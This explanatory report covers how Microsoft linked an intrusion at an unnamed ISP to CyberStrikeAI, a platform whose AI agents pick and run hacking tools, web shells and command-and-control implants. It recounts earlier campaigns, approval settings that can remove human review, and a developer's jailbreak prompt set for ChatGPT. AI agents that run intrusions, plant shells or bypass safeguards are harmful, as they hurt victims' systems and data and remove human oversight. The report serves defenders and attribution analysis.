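# How Microsoft linked the ISP intrusion disclosed in December 2026 to CyberStrikeAI

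## What CyberStrikeAI is and what linking an intrusion to a tool means

On 1 December 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) disclosed an intrusion at an unnamed internet service provider (ISP) and linked it to CyberStrikeAI, a platform in which artificial intelligence (AI) agents plan and run security tools. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that Microsoft based the link on an internet address that communicated with compromised machines at the ISP and served a CyberStrikeAI console, the web interface through which a person directs the platform. Microsoft concluded that the attackers controlled a copy of CyberStrikeAI, but added that this "doesn't show how each action was performed" or how the attackers and the AI divided the work.

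### How the platform works

A developer in China who goes by Ed1s0nZ wrote CyberStrikeAI for penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a computer system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought the project in late September 2026 and withdrew the open-source version two months later because attackers were abusing it, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

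*CyberStrikeAI*, the README file in which Ed1s0nZ introduced the code to its users, describes a server program written in Go. Users download the code, run a start-up script and open the console in a browser. Whoever installs a copy therefore controls it, and Ed1s0nZ and ThreatBook may not know that it exists. The program does not include a language model. The user enters credentials for a model service (Ed1s0nZ suggests GPT, Claude or DeepSeek), and the server sends text to that service and acts on the replies.

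Through the server, the model can run more than 100 security tools. Most are programs that testers also use directly, such as nmap for scanning networks, sqlmap for attacking databases through web pages and hashcat for cracking passwords. Each tool has a short text file, which Ed1s0nZ calls a recipe, that gives its command and settings and describes its purpose.

An orchestration engine organises the work. By default, a single agent handles the whole request, using a language model that picks a tool, reads the output and picks again until the job is done. The user can instead switch on several agents. A coordinator can give parts of the job to sub-agents, a planner can draw up steps that an executor carries out and a replanner revises, or a supervisor can transfer control to other agents and decide when to stop.

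Ed1s0nZ supplies at least a dozen predefined roles, including web application scanning and cloud security audits. Each role has an instruction that the server places before the user's message, and it can also include a list of permitted tools. Skills are folders of written guidance on subjects such as SQL injection, which means inserting database commands into a web request. An agent opens a skill by name when it needs one for a task, so the model does not have to read all of them at the start.

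CyberStrikeAI has two more functions that matter once a tester or attacker is inside a system. The first is managing web shells, which are scripts planted on a web server to run commands there remotely through ordinary web requests. A PHP web shell is one written in PHP, a common language for websites. CyberStrikeAI stores each shell's address and password and offers a terminal for typing commands, a file manager, and an assistant tab where an agent issues the commands instead. The second function is command and control, the channel through which an attacker directs compromised machines. CyberStrikeAI's server waits for contact from implants, small programs on the target machines that collect tasks and carry them out.

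The user also sets how closely a person supervises all this. In approval mode, the server holds each tool call until someone approves it, unless the tool is on an exemption list that the user writes. An installation may therefore require a person's approval for nearly every step or for none.

### From a typed goal to the next step

Suppose a tester wants to examine a device on her own lab network, at the private address 192.168.1.1. In the console she selects the Penetration Testing role and adapts one of Ed1s0nZ's sample requests to ask for a scan of the device that focuses on ports 80, 443 and 22 and reports any known weakness. Ports are the numbered channels on which a computer accepts connections. Web servers normally use 80 and 443, and remote login uses 22.

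The server puts the role's standing instruction in front of the tester's message and sends both to the language model, along with descriptions of the tools that the role permits. The model cannot scan anything itself, so it replies with a request to run nmap and supplies the two values the recipe requires, the target and the ports. The server combines these values with the recipe's fixed options, which make nmap try to identify the software behind each open port. It then runs the resulting command, after getting the tester's consent if she has asked for that step. Finally, it stores the call with its output and sends the output back to the model.

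Suppose nmap finds port 80 open and the other two closed. The plan no longer includes remote login. The model calls httpx, which collects details about a web server, and then nuclei, which checks the server for known flaws. Nuclei flags an outdated component, and the agent records the finding with a function named record_vulnerability. The tester can then read the finding and replay the steps in the console. If nmap had found only port 22 open, the same goal would have led to different commands.

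Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) describes agents that read a tool's output, change a timeout or an encoding after an error, and try again without the operator's intervention.

The tester could have reached the same finding by typing three separate requests, or by running the three programs herself without AI. The device would have received much the same traffic in each case, so only the records on her server would show which method she used.

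### Traces on the server, on the victim's machines and in the traffic

Those server records are detailed because Ed1s0nZ designed the program to save every conversation and every tool call in a database, along with web-shell connections and command-and-control sessions. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the program condenses it but keeps a transcript of the earlier exchange on disk. If nobody had wiped the disk of an attacker's server, an investigator who obtained it could read what the operator asked for and what the model did next.

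Investigators have recovered such material from attackers who used other AI tools. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the security firm CloudSEK found an exposed server belonging to Silent Lynx, a hacking group. The server held more than a dozen gigabytes of data, including records of an attacker giving instructions in Russian to an open-source agent called Hermes. CrowdStrike, another security firm, recovered transcripts from a campaign that used ARTEX, an AI penetration-testing framework similar to CyberStrikeAI. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in these transcripts the operator writes in Chinese at decision points and the agents do the work in between.

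Without the disk, an investigator can see only what the server shows any visitor. Ed1s0nZ's sample configuration makes the console accept connections on all of the machine's network addresses, so a copy on a rented server may be visible to the whole internet unless its user blocks access. A password protects the console, but the program can still be identified from its login page or its banner, a short text that a service sends to whoever connects. *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, from the internet traffic monitoring firm Team Cymru, describes how the firm's analysts recognised one attacker's server by a banner reading "CyberStrikeAI". A banner establishes that the program was running at an address on a given day, but not who logged in or what they did there.

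The traces on the victim's machines are mostly those of any intrusion: web shells in the website's folders, unfamiliar executables, and entries in the logs that record web requests and running programs. The AI does not run on those machines. In a campaign against educational institutions that the security company Kaspersky investigated, the implant had no AI built in and only executed what it received, and Zorz places the language model on the attacker's server. Under Ed1s0nZ's standard set-up, the model may instead run in its provider's data centre. In either case, the victim's logs can contain the commands that arrived and their timing, but not the reasoning or the instruction that produced them.

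Security companies publish some of these traces as indicators of compromise, which are details that defenders can search for in their own records, such as addresses, domains and file hashes (fingerprints computed from a file's contents). ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) reproduces two internet addresses, one domain and the hash of one PHP web shell from Microsoft's post. A match means that a machine deserves urgent attention. It is weaker evidence of which software the attackers used, because changing a single character of a script changes its hash, and an address may host different programs at different times. In the ISP case, the attackers replaced CyberStrikeAI with a different platform on the same infrastructure.

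Network traffic is the remaining source. Many network operators keep NetFlow records, which list the addresses that exchanged data, when they did so and how much they exchanged, but not the content. Team Cymru could use such records to connect the server bearing the CyberStrikeAI banner to firewalls that its user was targeting. The content is harder to obtain because CyberStrikeAI encrypts the channel to its implants. It can also send this communication as ordinary encrypted web traffic, which blends in with the other traffic leaving a company's network.

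Relays can also hide compromised machines. An internal relay is a compromised machine that forwards traffic for others that cannot connect outside the network. If an attacker controls four servers and three of them communicate through the fourth, records from the edge of the network will show only the fourth in contact with the attacker. Finding the other three requires logs from inside the network. The attackers at the ISP built a relay of this kind.

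### The tool, the AI's share and the operator

Tool attribution is a finding about which software was used in an intrusion. Traces on the victim's machines are weak evidence of CyberStrikeAI on their own, because the platform runs programs that many testers and attackers also run directly, and it is compatible with the web shells of older clients such as AntSword. A CyberStrikeAI console or banner on the attacker's server is much better evidence, particularly if the victim's machines communicated with that server while the console was running there. Some doubt remains even then, because an operator can keep several programs on one machine and send some of the commands through something other than CyberStrikeAI.

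Finding the console does not show how much the AI decided. The console's interface has both a chat window for directing agents and a terminal in which a person can type commands to a compromised server one at a time. Investigators could therefore find the same console whether a person conducted the intrusion by hand or agents conducted it almost unaided.

The campaign that Kaspersky investigated involved both manual work and an AI agent. Zorz reports that the attackers broke in by hand through a compromised database server, spent about a day on reconnaissance and then went quiet for two weeks. After they installed the CyberStrikeAI agent, it took two minutes to secure lasting access to the machine and survey it, then about five hours to map the wider network. An analyst who knew only that CyberStrikeAI was involved might have credited the AI with the break-in as well.

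Where transcripts exist, as in CrowdStrike's ARTEX case, an investigator can see who chose what. Without them, the investigator has to infer the division of work from how fast the commands came, how many tasks ran at once, and how each attempt followed from the last failure. These inferences are weaker because a practised intruder with prepared scripts also works fast and corrects mistakes.

Actor attribution is a finding about who carried out an intrusion, and it is the kind of finding that the tool's name helps with least. Before ThreatBook removed the project from the code-hosting site GitHub, users had made more than 1,300 forks, or copies, of it. The Hacker News found independent forks still online at the end of November, so having the program does not identify any one actor.

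An investigator also can't infer who used the tool from who developed it. Team Cymru assesses that the developer, Ed1s0nZ, has some ties to the Chinese government, but The Hacker News reported earlier in 2026 that the person whose server Team Cymru had identified by the banner was a suspected Russian speaker. Operators' actions and the traces they leave are better clues. In the Kaspersky case, these were Chinese comments in the scripts, the use of a Chinese online service and server restarts that fell mostly within business hours. They suggest a Chinese-speaking operator who kept something like regular working hours, although comments can also come from borrowed code, and Kaspersky did not link the activity to any known group.

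## How CyberStrikeAI servers were found before this case, November 2025 to November 2026

Ed1s0nZ uploaded the first CyberStrikeAI code to GitHub on 8 November 2025. Around then, Team Cymru saw few internet addresses running the program. A year later, scanners could find about 500 such addresses in a day, and security companies had reported attackers using CyberStrikeAI against firewalls, organisations in Japan, and educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. Investigators discovered these uses in different ways, which affected how much they could say about who was responsible.

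### The FortiGate campaign

Amazon disclosed the first case but did not mention CyberStrikeAI. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a post from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking attacker who broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. FortiGate devices are firewalls made by Fortinet that control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet.

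The attacker searched for firewall management pages that organisations had left open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords on devices without multi-factor authentication. AWS saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls themselves. From each firewall's configuration, the attacker then got more passwords and the layout of the network behind it. At several organisations the attacker reached the central directory of accounts, copied complete databases of login credentials and targeted backup servers, as attackers often do before deploying ransomware.

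The attacker had left working files on a publicly accessible server, so AWS had unusually good evidence about the person or small group involved. The files included AI-written attack plans, victims' configurations and the source code of custom tools. AWS inferred from extensive notes in Russian that the attacker spoke the language, and suspected a financial motive because the targeting was indiscriminate. It knew of no connection to a state-backed group.

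The files also showed that the attacker used at least two commercial language-model services to write tools and step-by-step plans. In one instance, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to get into machines they had not yet been able to reach. AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. When a target had patched its systems or closed the necessary ports, the attacker usually failed and moved on to an easier target.

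AWS published two internet addresses from the campaign and described one, 212.11.64[.]250, as infrastructure for scanning and exploitation. Team Cymru looked up this address in its port scan records, which list the services that answer at each address and any banner they return. One service there had the banner "CyberStrikeAI". Team Cymru then searched its NetFlow records and found traffic between the address and a FortiGate device.

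This is good evidence that the attacker had CyberStrikeAI, but it covers only part of the campaign. AWS recorded the address in use from 11 January to 18 February. Team Cymru's count of CyberStrikeAI servers starts on 20 January, and the company last saw the program at this address on 30 January. The two records overlap for at most 11 days of a 39-day campaign. The attacker may have removed the program after 30 January, or kept it running and blocked outside visitors.

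Team Cymru began its research after AWS published the address, at least 19 days after the banner was last seen. An investigator who checked only the live address at that point might have found nothing, so keeping old scans was useful.

The published evidence does not show how much of the scanning CyberStrikeAI did, although The Hacker News reported in March that the attacker used it "to execute the attacks". NetFlow records alone cannot show whether CyberStrikeAI or another program on the same machine sent the traffic. AWS describes someone who asked models for plans and scripts and ran well-known tools, including Nuclei, which works with or without CyberStrikeAI.

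### Ed1s0nZ's reported ties to the Chinese government

Team Cymru also investigated the developer, Ed1s0nZ, and assessed that they have "some ties" to the Chinese government, based mainly on two pieces of GitHub activity.

On 19 December 2025, Ed1s0nZ posted CyberStrikeAI to the Starlink Project of Knownsec 404, part of the Chinese security company Knownsec. Team Cymru, citing published research, says Knownsec works for the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence agency, and for the Chinese military. Much of what outsiders know about that work comes from a leak of more than 12,000 internal documents in late 2025. According to The Hacker News, the leak exposed hacking tools, stolen data and details of operations against other countries. The research firm DomainTools called Knownsec a "state-aligned cyber contractor".

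On 5 January 2026, Ed1s0nZ added a second-level individual prize to their GitHub profile. The prize came from the 2024 reward programme of the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD), which the MSS oversees. The programme rewards people who report security flaws, and Team Cymru argues that it exists to let the Chinese state collect unknown flaws before anyone makes them public. Ed1s0nZ later deleted the prize from the profile, which Team Cymru suggests was an attempt to hide the connection.

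The evidence fits a developer who works closely with the state, but it also fits a much looser relationship. A programmer who wants users may post a tool to a well-known company's project without working for that company. Someone who reports a flaw for a prize has dealt with a government body, but does not necessarily take orders from it. The deletion may point to closer ties, although a developer seeking users abroad might remove such a line because it looks bad. Neither the post nor the prize shows that a government agency paid for CyberStrikeAI, directed its development or used it.

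Ed1s0nZ's other projects are better evidence of the developer's interests than of any employer. Two, PrivHunterAI and InfiltrateX, look for flaws that let users gain more access than they should have. The Hacker News also lists a ransomware program named banana_blackmail and a set of prompts for getting around ChatGPT's restrictions. Ed1s0nZ has said that "everything shared here is purely for research and learning". Penetration testers write and study hostile code, so these projects are compatible with that statement, though the ransomware makes it harder to accept.

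Even proof of government direction would not have identified the FortiGate attacker. AWS relied instead on the attacker's notes and choice of victims, which would have been just as informative if the banner had shown a different tool.

### The 21 servers that Team Cymru counted

Team Cymru saw CyberStrikeAI at 21 addresses between 20 January and 26 February 2026, including the FortiGate attacker's server. It listed nine in China, six in Singapore, three in the United States, and one each in Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland. Team Cymru considered it natural that a Chinese-speaking developer's tool would be concentrated in Chinese-speaking places, and expected Chinese-speaking attackers to adopt it widely.

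The servers' locations are weak evidence of who used them. Most of the servers belong to large hosting companies such as Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei and DigitalOcean, which rent machines to customers elsewhere. AWS had described the user of only one server on the list. That user, the FortiGate attacker, was a Russian speaker, but the server was in Switzerland.

Team Cymru described the 21 addresses as a sharp increase in "operational usage". The number had clearly grown since November, when Team Cymru had seen few. But 21 counts every address seen over more than five weeks. Ten of them did not appear in the last four days of the study, and the list shows only five as active on the final day. Some of the servers may also have belonged to testers with permission to use the tool, because the banner is the same whether or not the user has permission.

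Team Cymru also saw a "high likelihood" that hackers working for the Chinese state might start using CyberStrikeAI, a forecast it based on the developer's contacts. The company did not report finding any such group using the program.

### Cases from Japan, Africa and Latin America

In October 2026, investigators obtained files from an attacker's exposed server, not just a banner. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes how TrendAI, Trend Micro's enterprise security division, examined the server. The files showed that CyberStrikeAI divided an operation among 44 agents, from first surveying a target to stealing data and writing reports. The platform also helped produce fake login pages in Japanese.

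TrendAI identified at least 19 organisations that the platform had tested for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. The operator had also targeted organisations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Each of the 19 organisations had its own report, in the same format and with an index of evidence. TrendAI took this uniformity as a sign that the platform had produced the reports through a fixed process, since notes a person took during the work would have varied more.

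TrendAI compared this server with two others that attackers had used against Japanese targets. On one, a person led the attack and used a language model to speed up planning and write tools. On the other, AI only helped an experienced operator develop tools and scripts. The files let TrendAI judge how much work the AI had done in each case, which a banner could not have shown. But TrendAI found no evidence that the three cases shared an operator, and it did not know which AI models the attackers had used.

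Kaspersky announced its own case on 2 November. CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» представила первый подробный технический анализ реальной атаки на организации* (2026) reports that CyberStrikeAI played a key role in attacks on educational organisations in Latin America and Africa. In this case, investigators could describe what happened inside a victim's network, where the attackers took over the Windows domain, a centrally managed group of computers and accounts. A domain administrator can control nearly all of them.

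A few days after the agent mapped the domain, the attackers took less than an hour to move to other machines, extract passwords from several of them and export a database. According to Zorz, they compromised domain administrator accounts within three to four days of installing the agent.

The three to four days include long stretches in which the attackers may have done nothing, while the busiest part of the work took under an hour. A defender who noticed the agent on its first day would still have had time to remove it, but much less time if they had waited for signs of password theft.

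Kaspersky's researchers told The Hacker News that in this scheme "the implant ceases to be a simple tool for executing the operator's commands". The implant still had no AI of its own, but a language model now chose its commands instead of a person.

Kaspersky's clues that the operator spoke Chinese fit Team Cymru's forecast about who would adopt the tool. They do not confirm the forecast about state-backed groups, because criminals and government employees can speak the same language and work the same hours.

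### ThreatBook buys the project and closes it

By the time these cases became public, ThreatBook had acquired CyberStrikeAI. Veloso (2026), in *ThreatBook acquires CyberStrikeAI in red team push*, reported on 2 October that the project had more than 6,600 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. ThreatBook, which has a product to sell, said that users had deployed CyberStrikeAI in more than 2,300 networks. That figure does not distinguish defenders from attackers.

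ThreatBook promised to keep the free version available and add controls against misuse, but anyone could keep an older copy without them or delete them from the code. It would also sell an enterprise edition that ran inside the customer's own network, recorded everything the agents did and required permission for each action. The company's chief executive, Xue Feng, argued that defenders should have the same capabilities as criminals.

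ThreatBook abandoned the plan in less than two months. On 26 November, it announced that it was ending the open-source version immediately and limited the closed edition to enterprises whose identity it had verified. It also warned users to question the safety of any forks elsewhere.

Before the closure, the project had more than 7,400 stars, according to The Hacker News, which counted them on an archived copy of the project page dated 10 October. Anyone who has a fork can install, change and share the program without ThreatBook's involvement. Servers that already ran CyberStrikeAI could keep running it without GitHub.

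Withdrawal may still reduce misuse over time, because newcomers have to look harder for a copy and ThreatBook no longer supplies free improvements. But withdrawal may also make servers harder to recognise. When most users installed the same official version, a scanner could search for its login page or banner, but the maintainer of an independent fork can change both.

### What Shadowserver's scans counted

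On 25 November, the day before ThreatBook's announcement, the Shadowserver Foundation published the broadest count so far in *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026). The foundation scans the whole internet daily for 15 platforms whose AI agents look for weaknesses and exploit them. On 23 November it found about 4,200 exposed copies, around 500 of which were CyberStrikeAI.

This is more than 20 times the number of addresses that Team Cymru had listed nine months earlier, even though Team Cymru's total covered more than five weeks and Shadowserver's covered one day. The two organisations each used their own methods to recognise the program, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of growth. Shadowserver's daily figures could also change suddenly. For example, its count of exposed copies of a platform called PentestCode tripled in a day to more than 600.

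The count of about 500 CyberStrikeAI installations is probably too low, because Shadowserver can recognise only those that respond to unsolicited requests. It is also not a count of attackers. Shadowserver notes that some of the 15 platforms are used for authorised testing and that security teams use them to find weaknesses in their own systems.

Shadowserver also runs honeypots, which are decoy machines that record attempts to attack them. Between 9 and 23 November, the honeypots received traffic from more than 80 addresses that were running one of the AI platforms. The scans found thousands of copies, so most of the exposed servers apparently did not contact the decoys. Those servers may still have been used in attacks, because an attacker who picks victims carefully has no reason to touch a decoy, and an attack sent through a different address would not be matched to the server.

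### What a widely available tool reveals about its user

CyberStrikeAI's wide availability does little to weaken the evidence that a particular intrusion used it. There are around 500 exposed copies among more than four billion IPv4 addresses, so a compromised machine is unlikely to communicate with one by coincidence. The growth from a handful of servers to hundreds does more to weaken the evidence about who carried out the intrusion.

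Finding a CyberStrikeAI console becomes weaker evidence against any one group as more attackers adopt the tool. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose investigators suspect a group that uses CyberStrikeAI in all its attacks, and they put the odds of its guilt at 1 to 1,000 before finding a console. If one in 100 other attackers used the tool, a console would be 100 times as likely to turn up if the group were guilty as if someone else were, and the odds would rise to 1 to 10. If one in five other attackers used it, a console would be only five times as likely, and the odds would rise to 1 to 200.

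The same reasoning applies to comparing two intrusions. In December 2025, investigators might have suspected that two attacks using CyberStrikeAI consoles had the same operator. By November 2026, this would have been a weak reason to connect them unless the consoles also shared an address, a domain or an unusual modification to the code. A modified version is more distinctive than the official one, at least until its author shares it.

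AWS gave defenders similar advice about the open-source tools used in the FortiGate campaign. The presence of these tools alone does not indicate a compromise, so AWS recommended looking at the surrounding behaviour. In December 2026, The Hacker News reported that Microsoft had traced the ISP intrusion to a CyberStrikeAI console, which could have belonged to any of hundreds of users.

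## The intrusion as Microsoft reconstructed it

Microsoft could not identify the console's user from the console itself, but it had detailed records of what the attackers did inside the ISP. Nexo Causal's *Microsoft descreve invasão a provedor de internet com apoio de IA* (2026), a Portuguese summary of a BleepingComputer report, describes these records as endpoint telemetry, the data that security software collects on individual machines. They confirm commands, running programs, file operations, database queries and some network events.

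### From the PHP application to the subscriber records

The attackers ran their first known commands through a custom PHP application on an internet-facing Linux server. Such an application runs under an account on the server, so anyone who can make it execute commands gets that account's access.

The first commands established the "host context, account, kernel, PHP restrictions, and relevant application files", according to Microsoft, as quoted by The Hacker News. The account determines which files an intruder can read. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and its version may point to known flaws. PHP restrictions are settings that stop scripts from doing certain things, such as starting other programs.

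The attackers then concentrated on the parts of the application that handled database access and did not survey the whole machine. ThreatRoundup reports that they read the application's security settings, database connection details and routines for decoding stored credentials. An application that logs in to a database by itself must be able to decode any password it stores in encoded form, and the attackers could read both the encoded password and the routines for decoding it.

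The subscriber records were in an Oracle database on another machine, according to *Linux, Oracle и искусственный интеллект. Рецепт массового взлома интернет-провайдера* (Antipov, 2026). The attackers queried them using the recovered credentials and helper code already in the application. The queries therefore came from a server that normally queried the database, which would have made them harder to notice. When some logins failed, the attackers tried again with other accounts and settings.

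The attackers were querying subscriber records about seven minutes after the earliest command Microsoft could recover. The Hacker News lists telephone numbers, account identifiers, names, addresses, connection locations and network identifiers for subscribers' equipment. The list does not include passwords, payment details or browsing histories.

The attackers checked which fields contained data, counted records and looked at samples, which helps an intruder decide what to copy. They then joined details from related tables. Suppose one table holds an account number, a name and a telephone number, and a second holds the same account number, the place where the line connects and an identifier for the modem. Joining the two links a named person to a location and a device. Someone who also had traffic records containing the modem's identifier could then find out whose traffic it was.

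### Three more servers and an internal relay

The attackers also used the first server to find a way into its peer servers, the other servers in the same organisation that it could reach. They read its application settings to see which web services it connected to, and sent those services test requests. One had an upload handler, the part of a web application that accepts files from users. If a handler accepts a PHP script and saves it where the web server will run it, an attacker can plant a web shell just by uploading it.

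The attackers used this method on several machines and had PHP web shells on three peer servers within 13 minutes of the first recovered command. Repairing the original PHP application would not have removed them from the network then, because they could send commands to the other servers through the new shells.

They also put native executables on the peer servers. These compiled programs run directly on the operating system, without the interpreter a PHP script needs. An executable can keep running and open its own connections, whereas a web shell normally acts only when it receives a web request. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Says AI Hacking Tool Breached an ISP in 13 Minutes*, places the executables after the web shells but gives no time for them.

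Antipov reports that only some machines could connect directly to the attackers' outside infrastructure. The attackers found a peer server that could connect out and used it as the internal relay for their programs on the other machines. Nexo Causal describes the relay as a server the attackers had already compromised, so it may have been one of the three with web shells.

Some of these steps happened at the same time. In a passage that Decipher quotes, Microsoft described "data collection, peer expansion, and relay setup overlapping". Ten minutes in, for example, the attackers may have been counting subscriber records through the first server while uploading a shell to another. A defender who cut off the database then would have interrupted the data collection but left the attackers free to spread to other servers.

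Defenders contained the intrusion after a few hours. Containment usually means isolating the compromised machines and cutting off the attackers' access. Neither Antipov nor Faisal reports who the defenders were or what first alerted them.

### The two clocks

Microsoft's figures in minutes and its figure in hours have different starting points. The table also includes the relay, which Microsoft said the attackers built "within minutes when direct outbound connections failed".

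| Event | Reported time | Measured from |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of subscriber records | About 7 minutes | First recovered command |
| Web shells on three peer servers | Within 13 minutes | First recovered command |
| Internal relay | Within minutes | Failure of direct outbound connections |
| Containment | Within a few hours | First recovered console contact |

The first recovered console contact is the earliest communication Microsoft found between the ISP's machines and the CyberStrikeAI console. Press accounts do not give the time between this contact and the first recovered command. The two may have been almost simultaneous, but Faisal reports that Microsoft's evidence does not establish one continuous command-and-control session, so they may also have been some time apart.

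It is therefore unclear where the 13 minutes fall within the few hours. If both periods began at the same time and "a few hours" meant three, the 13 minutes would be about 7% of the intrusion. The press accounts would then give hardly any times for the rest of the attackers' work.

Both starting points also depend on which records survived. If the attackers had tested the application a week earlier but no record remained, Microsoft's count would still begin with the first command it could retrieve. Microsoft said the timings cover "observed activity only, not any preparation before the first event". Preparation could include finding the application, working out how to run commands through it and setting up the console.

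Preparation can take much longer than the part of an intrusion that investigators time. In the Kaspersky case, timing the attack from the CyberStrikeAI agent's first command would have left out the manual break-in and the two-week wait after it.

The attackers took 13 minutes to reach three more servers after the first recovered command. That command was already running on the ISP's server, so the attackers were inside before the count began. Faisal's headline, which says the tool breached an ISP in 13 minutes, therefore misstates the finding. The article itself is more careful, and counts the seven minutes from the first command that Microsoft could recover.

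Fadda (2026) makes the same mistake in the title of *13 minuti per bucare un ISP*, and the text also wrongly places the executables and the relay within the 13 minutes. In the passage that The Hacker News quotes, Microsoft applies the figure only to the web shells. The tasks overlapped, so some of the relay work may have fallen within that period, but Microsoft's "within minutes" describes how quickly the attackers responded to the failed connections, not when they finished the relay.

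The seven-minute figure can be misread in a similar way. Antipov first counts it from the capture of the first server, but later explains that Microsoft counted from the first recovered command. The attackers could have controlled the server for some time before that command.

The intrusion was still fast from a defender's point of view. If the first recovered command had set off an alarm, the ISP would have had about seven minutes to act before the attackers reached its subscriber records, however long they had spent preparing. Not knowing how long they prepared matters more for judging the attackers, because someone who had already studied the application could move through it quickly with or without AI.

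### When the intrusion happened

Maniath and Jasmin published Microsoft's findings on 1 December 2026, but Microsoft does not appear to have said when the intrusion happened. Antipov, Faisal and Nexo Causal give no date for it, and Decipher calls it only "recent". The intrusion probably happened before December.

According to ThreatRoundup, the attackers' server was still offering the CyberStrikeAI console when the ISP's machines communicated with it. The Hacker News reported on 2 December that the attackers had replaced that console "over the past month" with Hounded, a modified and rebranded version of ARTEX. If both reports are right, the communication most likely took place in November or earlier.

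The earliest plausible date for the intrusion is 8 November 2025, when Ed1s0nZ uploaded the first CyberStrikeAI code to GitHub, which leaves a window of about a year. Decipher called the intrusion "recent", which suggests the later part of that window, but the word could equally describe an intrusion in the summer or in November.

A narrower date range for the intrusion would help other network operators decide how far back to search their records for the attackers' address. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days might find nothing even if the same attackers had been in its network in July. The date would also show whether the intrusion came before or after ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026.

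### The victim, the entry point and the stolen data

Microsoft did not name the ISP, and the press accounts don't include its country or number of subscribers. Security companies often withhold such details to protect the organisations they investigate. ThreatRoundup points out that customers have no list to check for their own provider. Without knowing the country, outsiders also can't tell which data-protection rules apply, or match the case to a breach notice that an ISP may have published.

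The ISP's anonymity also makes Microsoft's account harder to check. There is no public version of events from the ISP to compare with Microsoft's, and the news reports all derive from Microsoft's post, so their agreement on the seven and 13 minutes does not independently confirm those timings.

The flaw that let the attackers run commands is also unknown. ThreatRoundup notes that Microsoft gave no CVE number for it, which would identify it in the public catalogue of known software flaws. This is unsurprising because the catalogue mostly covers products that many organisations use, and the ISP's application was custom-made. Microsoft could still have described the type of flaw so that other companies knew what to look for in their own applications.

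According to ThreatRoundup, Microsoft classified the entry as "Exploit Public-Facing Application" in ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. This is the only published clue to how the attackers got in, and the category covers both programming errors and faulty settings. The attackers might have used a form that passed typed text to the operating system, for example, or an upload page like the one they later found on the peer servers.

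It is also unclear how much subscriber data left the network. Antipov assumes that the attackers stole customer data and writes that Microsoft did not say how many customers' data they stole. The Microsoft passages that The Hacker News and Decipher quote describe data collection and queries but don't give an amount.

Some data probably left the ISP's network, because the result of a command sent through a web application usually returns to whoever sent it. The attackers would then have seen at least the record counts and samples they requested. The amount taken depends on their queries, and the published account is compatible with the loss of anything from a few sample records to the whole subscriber database.

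## The CyberStrikeAI console at the address the servers contacted

Microsoft's records from the ISP's machines show what the attackers did there, but the evidence that they had CyberStrikeAI comes from a server outside the ISP's network, at the internet address 2.26.80[.]51. (The square brackets, a convention called defanging, stop software from turning the address into a working link.)

### From the traffic to the attackers' copy

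The Hacker News reports that the compromised hosts communicated with 2.26.80[.]51. Security software can record such connections directly, including which program opened them, where they went and when. Attributing the traffic to the attackers takes some inference, because a busy server also contacts outside machines for ordinary reasons, such as fetching updates, and the press accounts don't explain what set these connections apart. There would be little doubt that the traffic was the attackers' if it came from the native executables they had just put on the peer servers.

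It is also unclear how many machines contacted the address directly. Antipov reports that on the servers that had to use the internal relay, the attackers' programs connected to local listeners, which are programs that wait for connections inside the network. To link those servers to 2.26.80[.]51, an investigator would therefore have to show that the relay passed on what it received, for example by matching the times and sizes of its incoming and outgoing traffic.

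According to The Hacker News, the web interface at 2.26.80[.]51 and at an associated domain, internet-money[.]xyz, served a CyberStrikeAI console. Someone must have loaded the page or scanned the server to learn this. The page suggests that CyberStrikeAI was running behind it, an inference that is usually safe. The press accounts don't say whether Microsoft recognised the program by its login page, its banner or something else.

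The address and the domain probably count as one finding. If the domain pointed to 2.26.80[.]51, as "associated" suggests, Microsoft saw the same console at both. Hosting companies sometimes put many customers' websites on one address, so a page at the address may have nothing to do with a particular customer. Seeing the console at the domain as well adds a little evidence, because it fits a machine that one customer rented for the purpose.

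Finally, Microsoft called the console part of a "threat actor-controlled CyberStrikeAI instance", meaning a copy that the attackers ran. The press accounts don't mention any record of an attacker logging in, so this too appears to be an inference. The inference is reasonable because compromised machines are likely to contact a server that the attackers use.

The activity was probably not a penetration test ordered by the ISP, although CyberStrikeAI was built for such work, because defenders contained it and Microsoft presented it as an attack. The attackers may also have taken over someone else's installation, perhaps with a stolen password. Microsoft's wording would still be correct, but the hosting company's customer records would lead to the wrong person. The attackers later installed Hounded on the same infrastructure, so they evidently had more access than a web login.

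Team Cymru used similar reasoning to connect a CyberStrikeAI server to a FortiGate firewall. Microsoft, however, had records from the victim's own machines, so it knew that the machines at one end of the traffic were compromised. Traffic records alone can't show whether an attack on a firewall succeeded.

### The published indicators

ThreatRoundup lists four indicators of compromise that Microsoft published for the ISP case. Only the first two point to CyberStrikeAI.

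| Indicator | Reported role | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| 2.26.80[.]51 | Address that compromised servers contacted, which served the console | CyberStrikeAI, for as long as the console was there |
| internet-money[.]xyz | Domain associated with that address, which also served the console | CyberStrikeAI, for as long as the console was there |
| 78.47.123[.]137 | Network indicator, with no role given in press accounts | This intrusion only |
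| 9c70b61a4c0da2dd6d8c998a52c7b60c9d4005e2e36e658e94af9f18fb4f13f1 | SHA-256 hash of a PHP web shell | This intrusion only |

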